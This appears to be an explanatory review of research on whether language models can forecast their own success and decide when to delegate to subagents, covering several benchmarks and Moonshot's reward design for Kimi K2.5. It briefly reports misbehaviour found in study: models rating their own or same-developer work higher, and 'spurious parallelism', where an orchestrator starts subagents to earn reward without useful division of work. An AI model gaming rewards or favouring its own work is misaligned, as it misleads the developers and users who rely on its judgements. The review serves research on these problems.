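To decide whether to delegate a task to a more skilled model, a model first needs to predict how well it would do alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but newer and larger models generally weren't better at it. The Claude models were a partial exception, since the more capable ones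 were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, as measured by AUROC. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its forecast. The results therefore don't show how well a model can forecast after reasoning about a task, and developers usually deploy reasoning models with reasoning switched on.

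A second experiment attached money to the forecasts. Each model saw nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Succeeding at an accepted contract earned $1, and failing cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context so the model could learn from its record. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

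GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures. It stayed highly overconfident, its acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But its stated chance of success fell only a little, and its AUROC didn't improve, which means it became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

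Caution alone can raise a model's earnings if the model already has some ability to tell which tasks it can do. Suppose it can do half the tasks it is offered, earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, it earns 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30, or 20 cents per contract offered. An overconfident model can have enough information to choose this well and still accept everything, because all its forecasts are above 50%.

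Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, and that the errors came from the forecasts. This differs from the evidence on single tool calls, where models often reported needing a tool and then didn't call it, or called one they had reported not needing. One reason may be that the contract experiment asked for a probability along with each decision, and stating a probability may make a model more likely to act consistently with it. A model that delegates without first stating its chances of success may behave differently. The test is also fairly lenient. It estimates each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions it checks for consistency, so a very cautious model and a very bold one can both count as rational.

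The third experiment tested ten models on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model forecast whether it would eventually succeed. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better in their forecast after submission than in their first forecast. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

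The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap in confidence between the two groups was widest partway through. For these models, the best time to ask whether to bring in help may be after a few steps, before persisting on a failing task raises their confidence there too.

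### Judging work from outside

An orchestrator usually sees a task before the work begins and a report after it ends. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after the work on 100 larger software tasks. One instance of a model did the work. Other instances of the same model estimated its chance of success from the task and the existing code alone, from partial records of the run, or from the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another condition, the instance reading the patch had to look for bugs before estimating.

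| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% → 50% → 75% of the run | Forecast from the finished patch | AUROC: before the run → finished patch → bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% → 63% → 47% | 73% | 0.62 → 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% → 80% → 67% | 77% | 0.53 → 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% → 37% → 17% | 61% | 0.64 → 0.55 → 0.64 |

The average forecast depended heavily on what the forecaster saw. Claude's fell to 17% three-quarters of the way through the run, below the true success rate, but was 61% for the finished patch. The drop during the run did little to distinguish successes from failures, because confidence fell about as much on both, and for Claude slightly more on successes. Forecasters may simply find work more promising when it is finished.

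In one task, the model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a plausible patch, another instance put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

For all three models, forecasts made before the run separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made from the patch. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. GPT's AUROC before the run, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75. The evidence is stronger that none of the forecasts separated successes from failures well, even when the forecaster could inspect the finished work.

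Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence but more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. It lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so it gave developers almost no help in telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary forecasts cut calibration error much further than the bug search did, to 0.01 against 0.30. But with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected forecasts would have to lie fairly close to 35%. They would match the average success rate but be of little use for deciding which tasks to delegate. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, though again the sample is too small to be sure.

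Asking several models doesn't remove a bias that they share. Before the run, all three models agreed on whether the outcome would be success or failure for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A model's ratings can also depend on who wrote the work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than patches from another model family, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. An orchestrator with either bias would misjudge some helpers' reports even after reading them carefully.

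### Choosing a helper

An agent that knows its average success rate can still delegate the wrong tasks, because success varies so much between kinds of work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of data-analysis tasks and 20% of programming tasks, so it averages 50% on an equal mix. If a second agent would succeed at 60% of either kind, and delegating carries a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of success, the first agent should delegate when its own chance is below 55%. If it used its 50% average for every task, it would delegate both kinds, gaining 35 points on programming but losing 25 on data analysis.

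Real models also perform unevenly across different kinds of task. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) profiles 11 models from seven developers, using a fifth of the tasks in three existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 82% of the tasks that required it to follow a company's policies, at about 7 cents per success, and 55% of those with long inputs, at $1.96 per success. Some of these pass rates are rough because they come from as few as 11 tasks.

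The researchers then let each model work on the remaining tasks and delegate subtasks to the others. The helper saw only the text of the subtask. In one condition, the orchestrator knew only the helpers' names. In three others, it also found descriptions of them in its prompt, which came from public claims, from measured results or from two judge models' written summaries. In the last, it could look up the measured results with a tool, but they weren't in the prompt. The middle column gives the share of delegations that went to the helper with the best record on the skill the orchestrator was using at the time:

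| Information about the helpers | Sent to the best helper | Scored delegations | Score on general research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 | 40.7% |
| Public claims, in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 | 39.5% |
| Measured results, in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 | 40.3% |
| Judges' summaries, in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 | 39.3% |
| Measured results, on request | 29.5% | 122 | 40.8% |

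When the models could look up helpers' measured results, the share of delegations that went to the best helper doubled. Based on the counts, the models delegated to the best helper about 48 times when they had only the helpers' names, and about 36 times when they could look up results. Delegations to other helpers fell much more, from about 291 to 86. The models may have used the results to reject poor matches, or the extra tool may have made them delegate less for some other reason.

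Better choices of helper didn't improve the final results. Average scores in the four informed conditions stayed within 2.3 points of the names-only condition on all three benchmarks, with no statistically significant difference overall. The models delegated too rarely for their choice of helper to affect scores much. Even with names only, they averaged 0.41 delegations per research question, 0.17 per function-calling task and 0.02 per customer-service task. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.5 points on the research questions when it could look up results, but this was the largest of 132 comparisons, each from a single run, so part of the gain may be luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on the same questions with every kind of information than with names only.

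Gao, Wang and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would have raised scores by 15 to 31 points. Their calculation assumes the orchestrator hands over the whole task to the helper with the best record on the main skill involved. For a weak orchestrator, this is close to replacing it with a stronger model. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 17% on the research questions and would have reached 80%. The estimated gain shows that a better model was available, but better judgment about individual subtasks might not achieve as much. The best helper's score on a small sample also tends to overstate how well it will do next time.

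Some models also favoured helpers from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as random choice would have, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose another DeepSeek model 1.85 times as often. Claude models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance. A preference for familiar names could explain why descriptions drawn from public claims led to worse results than no descriptions, if those descriptions added information about reputation but little evidence.

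### When the orchestrator has to delegate

Information about helpers matters more when a model must delegate every subtask. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten orchestrators 400 tasks. They could not answer alone or use any tool except delegation, and all of them could assign work to the same pool of smaller models. The benchmark tests how well a model divides the work, chooses helpers and combines their reports, but not whether it knows when to delegate.

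With the same helpers available, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5% as orchestrator and Qwen3-30B averaged 25.2%. The difference sometimes came from the instructions they gave the helpers. On competition maths, no helper tested alone scored above 31.6%, but the score reached 83.0% when GPT-5.4 directed them. GPT-5.4 can probably solve many of these problems itself, so its instructions may have contained much of the solution even though it was not allowed to answer directly.

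Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Extra subagents don't help if they repeat one another's work or wait for the same result. A judge model that rated how each orchestrator handled the task gave its lowest marks for combining the subagents' reports, especially in long surveys and large tables of search results.

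Gao, Jin and colleagues then added notes from earlier runs to the orchestrator's prompt. The notes contained general workflows, short advice and descriptions of how each helper had performed. On four of the task types, GPT-5.4's scores rose by 0.25 to 6.5 points. Leaving out the descriptions of helpers lowered scores the most, by 2.5 points on average and by nearly 4 points on tasks that involve finding the cause of a software failure. These effects are small, since there were 50 tasks of each type and a single task can change a score by up to 2 points. They are still consistent with *DecisionBench*, where measured results were a better guide to helpers than public descriptions.

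### Needless and missing delegation

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' decisions about whether to delegate at all. Its 166 office tasks include analysing sales data and preparing a presentation from academic papers. Annotators judged that 89 of the tasks called for subagents and the other 77 didn't. Eight models ran every task twice, once alone and once with the option of calling specialised subagents.

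The table shows how often the model made the wrong choice in each group. The last two columns are ratios calculated from the benchmark's scores, where 1 means the same as working alone. The success ratio covers tasks on which the model delegated, and the cost ratio covers only those it then completed.

| Model | Didn't delegate when it should have | Delegated needlessly | Success, relative to alone | Cost, relative to alone |
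|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.7 |

As with single tool calls, models differed mostly in how readily they delegated. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 92.2% of the tasks that called for it and 93.5% of those that didn't, so its choice to delegate didn't indicate whether a task called for it. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished the two groups best, with delegation rates 33 and 31 percentage points higher on tasks that called for it, but both did not delegate on many of the tasks where the annotators wanted subagents.

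Changing the description of the subagents also changed how often the model delegated. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had three general-purpose subagents, it delegated 9.0% of the tasks that didn't need help and failed to delegate 52.8% of those that did. With a list of specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, the figures were 57.1% and 16.8%. The model delegated much more often with the specialists, but the gap between its delegation rates for tasks that needed help and tasks that didn't shrank from 38 percentage points to 26.

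The labels are weak evidence of whether a model lacks the skill for a task. The annotators looked for work that could run in parallel and for searches that would fill the main agent's context, and they gave every model the same label. When the researchers put the annotators' delegation plan into DeepSeek-V4-Flash's prompt, the model followed it closely. The longest chain of steps became about 13% shorter, but the model was no more successful than when it worked alone, and each completed task cost about three times as much. By the cost rule, a user who doesn't mind waiting would be better off without most of the delegation labeled "needed".

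Chance also affects the comparison with working alone. Ding, Wang and colleagues compared each model's run on each task with subagents available to its run without them. The run with subagents available was better in 625 pairs and worse in 703, but the main agent never delegated in 305 of the better runs and 254 of the worse ones. Their explanation is that instructions about delegation sometimes help a model find a better way to work alone. Ordinary variation between runs must also account for many of these cases. When the main agent did delegate, the result was better 320 times and worse 449 times.

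Delegation most often helped by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context or by running subtasks at the same time. In 124 cases, the model would have succeeded without delegating, so delegation only added overhead. When a task succeeded without delegation but failed with it, the main agent had usually passed on a subagent's error.

The test environment may have favoured some models. *MS-Eval* runs on Kimi-Code, an agent framework from Moonshot AI. Moonshot also develops Kimi K3, the only model that improved on success, speed and cost together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) argues that a model trained inside a different framework is in effect a different policy, because the framework determines the model's input and which actions it can take. GPT-5.6-Sol might delegate less in OpenAI's framework.

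### Teaching delegation by example

Some models delegate only after they are trained to. When Lan and colleagues gave their 30-billion-parameter base model a tool for calling subagents and detailed instructions to use it, the model never called it. The instructions did help a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On 200 difficult web research questions, it scored 47.7% with no subagents, 50.0% with the tool and a bare description of its inputs, and 57.7% with the full instructions.

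Those instructions mainly cover what the main agent and its subagents tell each other. The main agent has to tell each subagent why the subtask matters, what has been established so far, what remains uncertain and which leads have failed. Without this information, a subagent with an empty context tends to search aimlessly or repeat earlier work. The subagent has to cite a source for every important conclusion so that the main agent can check the report without having seen the search. The main agent still decides which lead to follow, which report to believe and when to stop.

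Lan and colleagues trained their own model on recordings of models working under these instructions. They kept only runs that ended in a correct answer and had no repeated calls or invented citations. In some runs, they paired a strong main agent with a weaker subagent so that the main agent had to deal with unreliable reports. The model learned to reproduce the text the agents wrote, but not the search results.

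On the full BrowseComp set of research questions, the trained model scored 68.1%, compared with 43.4% for the base model. About a third of this gain seems to come from better research by a single agent rather than from delegation. With subagents switched off, the trained model still scored 52.0% on the 200-question sample, against 43.5% for the base model. Each subagent also has its own 64,000-token context, so the full system can read far more than the base model could.

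The trained model appears to have learned to check its subagents' reports. On one set of questions, 26% of the main agent's actions were visits to web pages and 11% were searches, because it often opened the pages its subagents had cited. In one recorded example from the training framework, three subagents all gave the same Australian motorway as the answer. The main agent found that the clue about the construction company didn't quite fit and sent two more subagents to check it before answering.

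The method teaches a model how to delegate better than it teaches when to delegate. A run stays in the training data if its answer is right, whether or not the main agent could have found the answer just as well alone. The instructions tell the main agent to handle shallow subtasks itself, but the filter doesn't check whether it did. As with single tool calls, a model trained by imitation also learns to copy another model's choices, which may not suit its own abilities.

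### Rewards for delegating

Reinforcement learning could fit the choice to the model, but only if training produces both kinds of attempt. Moonshot AI met this problem with Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 subagents. On its Kimi website, the company describes "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself, and "spurious parallelism", in which it starts subagents to earn reward without dividing the work usefully. Its reward for the orchestrator, as Zhang sets it out, has three parts:

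$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first part rewards success on the task. The second rewards work in parallel, to counter serial collapse, and the third rewards completed subtasks, which makes it harder to earn reward with subagents that do nothing. Moonshot reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only success on the task counts in the end.

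The bonuses keep the orchestrator trying to delegate, but they can also favour delegation when it lowers the success rate. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, delegating earns a bonus of 0.2, and an orchestrator succeeds 90% of the time alone and 80% with subagents. The expected reward is then 1.00 for delegating and 0.90 for working alone. Once the bonus is removed, working alone has the higher expected reward, but the orchestrator will learn this only if it still works alone on some attempts.

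Removing the bonuses leaves an outcome-only reward, which doesn't train the orchestrator to stop delegating tasks it could do equally well alone. To discourage this, the reward would have to penalize the subagents' computation or the user's waiting time, depending on which the developer cares about.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reports benefits from using subagents on suitable work. On a benchmark that asks for large tables of facts, the system with subagents finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for correct and complete entries rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Hugging Face's commentary on the release, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, reports a rise from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp. These comparisons combine the effects of good delegation, extra context and any extra computation, so they don't show how often the orchestrator was right to delegate.

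Anthropic and OpenAI have published less about training. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, found that both companies describe how their coding products run agents in parallel but don't say whether they use reinforcement learning to teach the models to coordinate. For example, Anthropic has described sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler together over roughly 2,000 sessions, but that doesn't show how a model learned when to enlist such a team.

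### Why credit is hard to assign

When a task with many agents fails, the final reward doesn't identify the mistake. The orchestrator may have written a poor brief, a subagent may have misread a page, or the orchestrator may have ignored a correct report. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed, which, according to Hugging Face, avoids having to work out which agent caused a failure. The orchestrator can then learn what to expect from its subagents. But those expectations may become outdated when the developer replaces the subagents with better ones, just as labels for what a model knows become outdated when the model improves.

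Long runs weaken the signal further. A Kimi K2.5 run can contain up to 1,500 coordinated steps. If the reward is spread evenly over them, a warning that saved the whole task gets the same credit as a routine message. Zhang describes methods that divide the credit more finely. One, C3, replaces a message with alternatives and estimates how the outcome would have changed. Another, SHARP, estimates each agent's contribution to the team's result, but it assumes a fixed team, whereas an orchestrator decides during the run how many agents to use.

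The decision to delegate is also hard to evaluate. If an orchestrator starts a subagent and the task succeeds, the run doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. If it doesn't start one, there is no subagent's work to credit. Zhang found no work among the 84 in the survey that assigns credit for deciding not to delegate or explicitly trains a model to decide when to stop.

As with search, the developer can get the missing comparison from several attempts at the same task, by forbidding delegation in half of them, allowing it in the rest, and comparing the success rates. But with four attempts of each kind and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 35 percentage points, far more than the few points that often determine whether delegating is worthwhile. Averaging over many similar tasks would reduce the error but take a lot of compute, because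 eight attempts of 1,500 steps each come to 12,000 steps for a single training task.
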